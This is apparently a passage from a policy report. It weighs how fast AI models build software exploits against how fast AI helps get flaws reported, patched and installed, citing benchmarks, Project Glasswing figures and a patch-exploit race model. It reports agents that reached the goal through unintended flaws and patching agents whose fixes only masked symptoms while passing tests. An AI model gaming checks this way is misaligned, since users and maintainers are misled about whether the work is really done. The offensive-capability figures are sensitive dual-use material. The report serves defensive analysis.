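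Anthropic's previous models could find flaws but could rarely exploit them. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. These were repeated attempts on one set of flaws in one browser component, so they do not amount to 181 new items for an arsenal. A broader test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash at each on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

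### Outside tests of exploit building

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 898 real flaws that vendors had already fixed. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. University researchers designed the test with feedback from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic helped run its own models. The agent receives the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to make the program run forbidden code and retrieve a secret value as proof. Since the agent is given the flaw, the test measures only how well it can build the exploit.

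Standard defences were off in the first round. Wang and colleagues then repeated every success with the defences on.

| Model | Exploits with defences off | Exploits with defences on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 17.5% of the flaws without defences and 5% with them. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so even a perfect exploit builder might score well below 100%. The ranking of models depends on the target. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 22 exploits to 12 without defences and 8 to 3 with them. Opus 4.7 scored below the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often stopped early after concluding that a flaw was not exploitable.

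Wang and colleagues also recorded what most of the runs cost. GPT-5.5 spent an average of $34.55 per flaw, including failures, or about $31,000 for the whole set. That is roughly $260 for each of its 120 exploits. Divided among only the 21 exploits it could rebuild with defences on, the same total is about $1,500 each, excluding the cost of the second round.

A well-funded holder could get more out of the same models than the table suggests. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after the second hour. In the two-hour runs, Mythos Preview exploited 56 flaws that no other model did, and GPT-5.5 exploited 26 that no other model did. Together, all the runs, including the longer ones, exploited 239 flaws, or 27% of the set.

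The official scores exclude cases in which an agent retrieved the secret through a different flaw from the one it had been given. Mythos Preview did this 69 times and GPT-5.5 did it 90 times. Usually the agent had come across an easier flaw nearby, but sometimes it judged the original flaw useless and looked for another. Wang and colleagues had good reason to exclude these cases, since an agent may simply remember a known flaw in an old version, but someone stocking an arsenal would not care which flaw the agent used.

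A second test, ExploitBench, comes from Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd. It contains 41 repaired flaws in V8 and divides exploit building into 16 capabilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. An agent that can run any code has escaped V8's internal sandbox and controls roughly what one browser tab controls. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached this level on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the same tools, although one did twice with a proprietary set-up.

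The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also run ExploitBench. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 in CAISI's test, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time. These scores give credit for partial progress, so they make the gap look smaller than the count of finished exploits does, and finished exploits are what matter for an arsenal. Epoch AI, a research group that collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks, likewise called Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development.

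Both tests cover only some targets. They use code that anyone can read, and ExploitGym includes no flaws in Windows, iOS or Android. No one has publicly measured how quickly AI can produce exploits for a current iPhone, which are probably what a state most wants.

### The models that followed

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. In the September system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperforms the cheaper Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 is better still at finding vulnerabilities. These look like steady gains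 after the jump in April, when successes on the Firefox test rose from 2 to 181.

Prices also fell. Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens, which The Hacker News (2026) puts at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The price per token dropped by more than 60% in the seven months from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2. The cost per exploit may have fallen by more or less than that, depending on how many tokens each model needs.

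SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5, from July, was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at turning them into exploits. Anthropic says this was deliberate and that it avoided training the model directly on offensive tasks. Defenders can repair a flaw without the exploit an attacker would need, so models like Opus 5 should help to empty arsenals more than to fill them. But that depends on how the developer chooses to train the model, and another company could train a similar one differently.

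Estimates of the overall pace vary with what people count, and neither of the two here measures how fast an arsenal grows. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came in well above that trend, but leaves open whether a faster trend had begun. Cheng and colleagues found that the money Anthropic's recent models could steal, in simulation, from flawed smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) doubled every 0.7 months. But they used only 12 contracts, and breaking one that holds a lot of money can change the total greatly.

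### From a bug to a weapon

Counts of AI findings often lump together things of very different value. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) uses four categories. A candidate report describes a suspected security defect. It becomes an accepted vulnerability when the maintainers confirm that it is a security issue. An exploitable vulnerability also has a credible attack path. An operational exploit chain combines flaws, techniques and a delivery method, and gives access under real conditions.

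Opus 4.6's work on Firefox shows that an AI can find many bugs without producing an operational weapon. The model produced 112 reports in two weeks. Carlini and colleagues say that every report described a real bug, but Pesoli and colleagues count only 22 accepted vulnerabilities among them, 14 of high severity. Several hundred attempts to exploit the bugs, costing about $4,000, then yielded two exploits. Both worked in a test environment with security features removed, but Firefox's other defences would have stopped them.

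Pesoli and colleagues add up the cost of a search like this as follows:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

C_G is the cost of generating candidate reports, C_V of validating them and removing duplicates, and C_I of showing that a flaw has real impact. C_R covers preparing a repair with its tests, and C_T covers the maintainers' work of reviewing and shipping it. An attacker has no use for a repair and can drop the last two terms. The cost of one exploitable flaw is then

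(C_G + C_V + C_I) / (N × p × q)

where N is the number of candidate reports, p the share that are genuine vulnerabilities and q the share of those that are exploitable. Generating twice as many reports at the same price each does not make an exploit cheaper if the extra ones are worthless, because p falls as N rises.

The Firefox search gives N = 112 and p = 0.196, but nobody has published its q. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of the 185 V8 flaws in ExploitGym, or 9%. If that rate carried over to Firefox, the 22 vulnerabilities would yield about two exploits. Pesoli and colleagues did not know what the search had cost, so they assumed $5,000 to $20,000 for generating the reports and $5,600 to $56,000 for human experts to validate them. On those assumptions, each exploit would cost between $5,300 and $38,000, before the cost of building it. An attacker might skip most of the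 human validation, since a working exploit proves the flaw is real. That would lower the range to between $2,500 and $10,000. These estimates combine data from two browsers and two models with guessed prices, so they indicate little more than an order of magnitude.

AI has clearly lowered C_G. It reads unfamiliar code, suggests where to look, writes test programs and drafts reports at little cost. It also lowers part of C_V, at least for memory errors that a tool can confirm. Pesoli and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that the bottleneck was moving from finding flaws towards judging which are exploitable and getting them repaired. C_I now looks lower as well, for attackers. ExploitGym, published the same month, puts the cost of GPT-5.5's exploits in the hundreds of dollars without defences and in the low thousands with them.

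The equation does not cover building an operational chain, the stage where AI's contribution is hardest to judge. A chain has to work on the versions the target runs, often on the first try, and without setting off an alarm. It also needs a working exploit for every step. Ten new exploits that work inside a browser's sandbox add nothing to a holder's stock of complete chains if the holder has no way to escape the sandbox.

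There is some evidence on two of these requirements. The four-flaw browser exploit shows that Mythos Preview can chain flaws together, and Carlini and colleagues say they tested their zero-day exploits on fully hardened systems. On reliability, Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time, using a plan that Lee had discussed with the developer of an earlier exploit and dismissed as too complex.

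It is less clear whether AI can use exploits without being detected. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. According to an AISI post quoted in Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), a later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second network that the first version had failed to solve. But the networks had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for triggering alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, which an intelligence service would need to know if it wanted to keep its exploits secret.

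### Turning patches into exploits

Attackers can also refill an arsenal by studying patches. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out where the flaw was, then build an exploit for it, called an n-day exploit. AI shortens that work, and each flaw that defenders find and patch gives attackers another patch to study.

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and built working exploits in more than half of its attempts. In one case it built an exploit from an automated tool's crash report in half a day, for under $1,000. The flaws had been public for over a year, so the model may have seen discussions of them in its training data. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the model wrote similarly sophisticated exploits for new flaws. At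 least two of the exploits, the ones they describe in detail, need a special permission that most hardened machines do not grant.

ExploitBench comes close to the same situation because it gives the agent both the vulnerable version and the patch. Mythos Preview's 21 successes out of 41 suggest that it could turn about half of such V8 patches into exploits that take over the engine. An attacker would still need a way out of the browser's outer sandbox.

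The gain from speed alone may be modest. Given Lohn and Jackson's average wait of 144 days before a patch is installed, an attacker who takes 22 days to build an exploit, as RAND's group did, still finds 86% of machines unpatched. An attacker who takes half a day finds nearly all of them unpatched and gets about 16% more machine-days of use over the exploit's whole life. Speed makes a much larger difference against a careful target that installs every patch within two weeks, because the slower attacker's exploit is ready too late, while the faster attacker can use theirs for most of those two weeks.

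Cost probably affects the supply more. A team that needed weeks of expert work for each n-day exploit could study only a few patches. If each exploit costs under $1,000, the team could try hundreds of patches, including those for obscure products that only one of its targets uses.

Even so, more exploits do not necessarily lead to more attacks. Pesoli and colleagues cite the security firm VulnCheck, which tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025. By the end of the year, it had confirmed real attacks on only about 1% of that year's vulnerabilities. Some of the published exploit code was AI-generated and so poor that it made risk assessment harder. Of the flaws first seen exploited in 2025, 29% were attacked on or before the day they were published, so building n-day exploits faster would not have helped with those. Mosk's study of 2026 also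 found that when large US firms with access to Mythos Preview began disclosing far more flaws, the number that attackers exploited did not rise.

### What attackers have built with AI

Laboratory results show what a model can do, but there is still little evidence from real attacks. In May 2026 Google reported finding a zero-day exploit that attackers had built with AI. One case shows that this happens but is not enough to estimate how often. The PaperCut campaign relied on recently disclosed flaws, so it counts as n-day exploitation.

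For comparison, Pesoli and colleagues cite Google's count of 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. A large increase in that number would suggest that AI is filling arsenals, but the lack of one would not prove that it isn't. Investigators count only the exploits they detect, and a service that stockpiles exploits leaves no trace until it attacks. Attackers also choose the easiest way in, so if a stolen password will do, they have no reason to use a new exploit, even one that took little effort to make.

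### Who has these models

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a restricted group of companies for defensive work, under Project Glasswing. It now sells the model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, but organisations have to apply for access. When Fable 5 came out in June, it passed suspicious cyber requests to a weaker model. OpenAI also blocks such requests. GPT-5.5, with its default filters on, stopped before taking any action in 88% of Wang and colleagues' exploit tasks and made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

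Using the best public American models to refill an arsenal therefore requires either approval or a way around the safeguards. Mosk notes that Anthropic does not offer its services in China or Russia and bars companies whose majority owners are in these or other unsupported regions. States without access can use their own models or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

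*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the best public measure of how far open-weight models trail the most capable models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored 32% on ExploitBench, up from 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. But Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the benchmark's 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits.

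The lag depends on the task. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It averaged 17 steps, just above the 16 that AISI had recorded for Opus 4.6, a model from February, which suggests a lag of about five months. Kimi K3 scored zero at building complete browser exploits, which Mythos Preview could already do in April, and that score can't be used to estimate how long catching up will take. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. Fable 5.2 is already available at that level to users who accept its safeguards. Once an open-weight model reaches it, a state will be able to run as many copies as its computers allow, without a company monitoring what it builds.

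## How fast can AI get flaws repaired?

AI can now build some exploits in hours, but an exploit keeps working until the target installs a repair. Before that can happen, someone has to report the flaw, and the maintainers (the people who look after the software) have to reproduce and triage it. Then a programmer has to write and test a patch, and the project has to release a version that includes it.

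AI has sped up patch writing more than any other step in repairing flaws. In the largest competition so far, automated systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. The other steps still depend on people. For example, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 flaws its models found in open-source software, and maintainers had released fixes for 629 of them.

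### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software with no human help. Forty-two teams competed in the 2024 semifinal, and seven reached the 2025 final. *SoK* (2026), by Zhang, Park and colleagues, describes the competition's design. Some of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

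The final ran for about 143 hours. Each system had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language-model credits, and its builders could not intervene once the round began. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real C and Java projects, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Most of these imitated past flaws without copying them, so that memorised answers would not work. Some tasks covered a whole codebase, as when a project is about to release a new version, and others covered only a recent change to the code. The organisers also supplied harnesses, small programs that feed input to one part of the software, so the systems did not have to work out how to run each project.

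Systems earned points for four kinds of submission:

| Submission | Points |
| --- | --- |
| An input that proves a flaw by triggering it | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the software working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on a warning from a code-checking tool | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links the submissions about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail. Wrong submissions reduced the score for a task slightly. A system that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

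### How the top three systems worked

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, built its system, Atlantis, on the idea that many independent methods catch more than any single one. Several bug-finding modules shared promising inputs with each other. Some were fuzzers, programs that try many variations of an input until something crashes. Atlantis also had eight patching agents with different designs, and it stopped as soon as one of them produced a patch that passed its checks.

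Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, came second with Buttercup. Its engineers split the job into fixed steps and used language models only where ordinary tools fell short. Separate agents worked out the cause of a flaw, fetched the relevant code, wrote the patch and reviewed failed attempts. The firm avoided expensive reasoning models because it thought cheaper ones would be good enough if the problem was divided well.

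RoboDuck, from the American and South Korean security company Theori, gave its language models the most freedom. It listed suspected bugs, and its agents filtered them, tried to trigger them and wrote patches. It could also patch flaws it had failed to trigger. Since nothing confirmed that these flaws were real, RoboDuck held their patches back for at least 45 minutes and took its earlier success rate into account before submitting them.

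| System | Final score | Points from patches | Share of patches correct | Points lost to inaccuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 171.0 | 83.8% | 0.4 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 100.9 | 79.2% | 0.6 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 101.6 | 31.7% | 16.3 |

Atlantis won largely because it kept running. Buttercup showed no activity after the third of the seven phases, and RoboDuck showed none after the fourth. Basic tools could find about half of the planted flaws, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that ran those tools reliably would have finished in the top three.

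RoboDuck came third even though fewer than a third of its patches were correct, and it would have come second without its accuracy penalty. Most of its wrong patches came in bursts on one or two tasks. Volunteer maintainers would be much less forgiving, since each wrong patch takes up an evening of their time. Trail of Bits (2025) puts Buttercup's accuracy above 90%, presumably counting every kind of submission, and its cost at $181 per point.

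### What the systems found and repaired

According to the official results in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. The repaired flaws are 80% of those found and 68% of those planted, though the text wrongly describes the 68% as a share of "the vulnerabilities identified". A correction at the foot of the page clarifies this and reduces the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, so older accounts give 77% found and 61% patched.

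DARPA (2024) reported that competitors found 22 planted flaws in the semifinal and patched 15. It later gave these results as 37% and 25%, which implies that about 59 flaws were planted.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws | about 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Repaired, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

Most of the improvement came from finding more flaws. The share of discovered flaws that the systems repaired rose only from 68% to 80%. The two rounds used different software, so this comparison is rough.

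The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 patches were for Java, and three of them fixed flaws that the system had not managed to trigger. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 unplanted flaws in ten projects. The systems had patched 12 of them, or 48%, well below the share of planted flaws repaired.

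The average cost of $152 is per task, which the slides define as any successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle, so fully handling one flaw takes several tasks. The seven teams spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched gives about $6,600 per flaw. This figure overstates the cost for a single system, because the teams repeated one another's work, but it includes the cost of searching for flaws and is probably closer than $152 to the cost of a repaired flaw.

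Four of the seven systems became free to download on the day of the results, and the other three followed. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built the technology into software used in critical infrastructure. Adoption has been harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that the systems were made for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, while a volunteer needs something cheap that runs on one machine. A follow-up project, OSS-CRS, has begun to make the systems easier to run and combine. In February 2026 the researchers still listed low-cost versions and a standard way to connect the systems to open-source projects as future work.

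### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

An AI patching system usually looks for the cause of the flaw, writes a change, rebuilds the program, reruns the input that triggered the flaw, and then runs the project's own tests. If something fails, it tries again. These checks show only that one known input no longer causes a crash and that the features covered by tests still work, so a faulty patch can easily pass them.

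Zhang and colleagues gave two simple agents the 63 planted flaws and inputs that triggered them, then had two reviewers check every patch that passed the automatic tests. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025.

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Flaws with a patch that reviewers accepted | Share that failed review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 53 | 33 | 38% |
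| A small agent specialised in security patches | 57 | 31 | 46% |

Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the flaw. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, for instance, an agent would limit how many times the loop could run without fixing the faulty logic. Other patches closed one path to the flaw but left another open, or changed the program's behaviour in ways its tests did not cover. One patch to an image library gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges, and another introduced a memory leak.

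An incomplete patch may be only a nuisance to someone who holds an exploit. If the patch leaves the cause of the flaw in place, a small change may make the exploit work again, and the maintainer will have already closed the report.

The model calls for this experiment cost about $340, while checking the patches took two person-weeks. Current models are much stronger and probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a maintainer can't tell which patches are wrong without reviewing them. The more accurate systems in the competition tended to test a patch against several inputs that trigger the flaw, fuzz the patched program for a few minutes, or have a language model criticise the patch. Shellphish, which did all three, had no incorrect patches, though Zhang and colleagues attribute that partly to which flaws it happened to patch.

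Google DeepMind announced a patching agent called CodeMender in October 2025. By then it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and researchers had reviewed each one before submitting it. Its success rate can't be calculated from that count without the number of failures. CodeMender also rewrites code that has no known flaw, which may matter more to arsenals. For example, it added automatic bounds checks to parts of libwebp, an image library with a flaw that attackers used in 2023 to break into iPhones without any action by the user. Such checks can make a whole class of flaws unusable, including ones that only an exploit's holder knows about.

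Maintainers may also act faster when a report comes with a fix. Trail of Bits has been working to repair flaws in 70 open-source codebases, and many of its listed reports link to a proposed fix. By late October 2026 it had filed 2,036 reports, and projects had accepted 466 fixes. That is 23% of the reports, about twice the share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had patched. The two efforts cover different projects, so the attached fixes may explain only part of the gap.

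### Project Glasswing and its backlog

About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software joined Project Glasswing at its start in April 2026 to scan their own code with Mythos Preview before equally capable models became common. Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also scanned open-source projects.

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Companies that found flaws in their own products could often repair them quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 for a single version of Firefox. Pesoli and colleagues put Firefox's security fixes from all sources at 423 in April. One release from the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. Business customers of Claude Security, a separate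 Anthropic product that scans code and proposes fixes, used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Open-source projects moved more slowly. Anthropic's policy is normally to publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. For a minority of its reports, one of six outside security firms first reproduces the problem, judges its severity and checks that no fix exists. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts a security mailing list, preserves the dashboard's figures from May, which can be compared with November's.

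| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with a report | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported and not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week and maintainers released about 23 patches a week. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

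In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most reports were still within the 90-day window, some projects fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason has since weakened, because even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later.

Some of those open reports will never need a patch because they are duplicates or false alarms. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be real flaws, including flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix.

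Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher and counts only 217 fixes. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, the counts differ because the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure for an arsenal, since a fix defeats an exploit either way.

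VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, traced 442 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026. The public part of Glasswing has therefore added very little to the total number of flaws that defenders repair, despite producing tens of thousands of candidate flaws. The count excludes flaws that Glasswing's partners quietly fix in their own products.

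### Triage is the narrowest step

Much of the backlog builds up before maintainers see a report. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports through that route. The projects already knew about some of the remaining findings, which number about 4,100, and Anthropic says many more are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

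Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service, OSS Scanner, that bypasses this queue. Since October, projects that sign up have received the model's reports without human review. Maintainers get findings sooner but must triage them themselves. On its *OSS Scanner* page, Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

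curl's experience shows how much work this can be. According to VulnCheck, the project rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess. Cornelißen recounts that in May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview and ended up with one minor flaw. On 26 October, curl stopped taking low- and medium-severity reports in private, citing an avalanche of reports from all sources. People now have to post them in public, where attackers can read them before a fix exists. curl is unusually well tested, so most projects probably have more real flaws to find.

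Filtering AI findings before reporting them spares maintainers this work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Money may also help. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic has put $35 million of credits into a fund that will pay for, among other things, patching widely used projects and automating that work.

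The backlog probably matters more for some parts of an arsenal than for others. Phones, browsers and desktop operating systems come from companies with paid security teams, and Mosk found that large vendors' repair times did not lengthen as disclosures rose. Exploits for those products could therefore be lost quickly once a defender finds the flaw. Exploits for a small library maintained by a few volunteers may survive for months after the flaw is reported, and whoever holds the exploits may never learn of the report.

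### Fixed in the code but not in the release

A patch helps users only when it reaches a version they can install. Many projects develop new code on a main branch while still supporting older releases, so someone has to copy each security fix back into those releases. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) discusses Nisimi's search for fixes that had not been copied back, and says such a search used to be very hard but is now very easy.

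A fix on the main branch of an open-source project is public, so attackers can use it to locate the flaw in every release that lacks the fix. Projects have traditionally kept quiet about a flaw until the fixed version was ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this silence now protects users less, because AI agents can build a working exploit from small public clues. On this view, projects have to patch and release faster because the time between the first hint and the first attack is shrinking.

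### The race between patch and exploit

Lohn and Jackson published their model of this race in 2022, before AI agents could do any of this work well. For a flaw that becomes public before a patch exists, they describe three delays with curves fitted to studies from the 2010s. If t is the number of days since the flaw became public, or since the patch's release in the second case, the curves are:

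- share of flaws with a patch: 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57)
- share of systems that have installed an available patch: 1 − e^(−t/144)
- share of flaws with an exploit: 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t)

The exponent of 0.57 in the first curve is below 1, so the chance that developers will write a patch in the coming week falls as time passes after disclosure. In the second curve, the chance stays the same every day. The third curve is based on a public archive of exploits. It also closely matches how long the private group that RAND studied took to build exploits, once Lohn and Jackson allow for flaws that the group chose not to exploit.

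The model's peak of 41% on day 55 is the share of systems still unpatched (roughly 78%) multiplied by the share of flaws that have an exploit (roughly 52%).

If attackers can build every exploit immediately, the second factor becomes 1, and the exposed share on day 55 rises from 41% to 78%. A system is then exposed until its patch is written and installed. Based on the curves, writing takes an average of 29 days and installation takes 144.

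| With instant exploits | Wait for the patch | Wait for installation | Average exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delays as in 2022 | 29 days | 144 days | 173 days |
| Instant patches | 0 | 144 days | 144 days |
| Installation five times as fast | 29 days | 29 days | 58 days |

Writing patches perfectly reduces exposure by 17%, while installing them five times faster reduces it by 66%. The real benefit of instant patches would be even smaller, because 78% of flaws in the model's data already had a patch when they became public.

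AI has changed exploit writing more than any other input. In Lohn and Jackson's curve, about half of flaws are exploited after 50 days, while Mythos Preview has taken as little as half a day to write an exploit. It still fails on many flaws, so instant exploits are an upper limit.

The evidence on patch writing is mixed. The delay in the model runs until a patch is available to users, which includes triage, review and release, so the competition's 45 minutes covers only part of it. Anthropic says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that already have a patch, and most of those reported do not, so it is not directly comparable with the model's 29 days.

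AI could also change the 78%. If finders publish on schedule while maintainers still have a backlog, more flaws will become public without a patch, and delays in writing patches will matter more than they did in 2022.

Patch installation shows no sign of having sped up, and Verizon's figures suggest that it has slowed. Those figures cover only how organisations handled selected flaws, so they cannot directly replace the 144-day average. Lohn and Jackson explain that the delay is hard to shorten because some machines cannot go offline for an update, and many organisations will not install one until they are sure it won't disrupt their work. AI could address the fear of disruption by testing updates against a company's own systems before installation. Updating machines that cannot go offline requires spare machines or equipment that can update while running.

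## Do defenders' AI tools find the flaws that attackers hold?

Even a patch that reaches every machine within a day removes nothing from an arsenal that had no exploit for that flaw. Suppose a browser has 5,000 flaws that its maker doesn't know about, and a state holds exploits for five of them. Defenders use AI to find and repair 1,000. If they are as likely to repair a flaw the state can exploit as any other, the state should expect to lose one exploit, and it has a 33% chance of keeping all five. If they are only a fifth as likely to repair a flaw the state can exploit (an overlap of 0.2 in the stock model), its chance of keeping all five rises to 82%.

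Measuring the overlap directly would require comparing a holder's secret list of flaws with the flaws defenders have repaired. RAND could do something like this for the years before AI because one group of exploit builders opened its records. Nobody has published a similar comparison for AI tools, so the evidence is indirect. Google says it once found a flaw that attackers were about to use, and Mosk has studied what happened to attacks on large software companies after those companies got Mythos Preview. Several organisations also count the zero-days that investigators catch in use.

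### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaws

Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches code for unknown flaws. Google DeepMind develops it with Project Zero, Google's team of specialist flaw hunters. According to Willison (2024), the first version ran on the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google built it partly because attackers kept using variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Fuzzing was missing those variants. A defender who uses an old patch to look for similar mistakes is searching where attackers also search, so this method should find flaws that attackers hold more often than a search of randomly chosen code.

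Big Sleep found its first real flaw in 2024, in SQLite, an open-source database engine that many other programs include. Google Project Zero (2024) reported it to the developers in early October, and they fixed it the same day. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers had tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed. But Hasnain's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* quotes the team's view that a fuzzer built for that target would probably do at least as well. The find can't have removed much from any attacker's arsenal, because the flaw was in a version of SQLite that had not yet been released.

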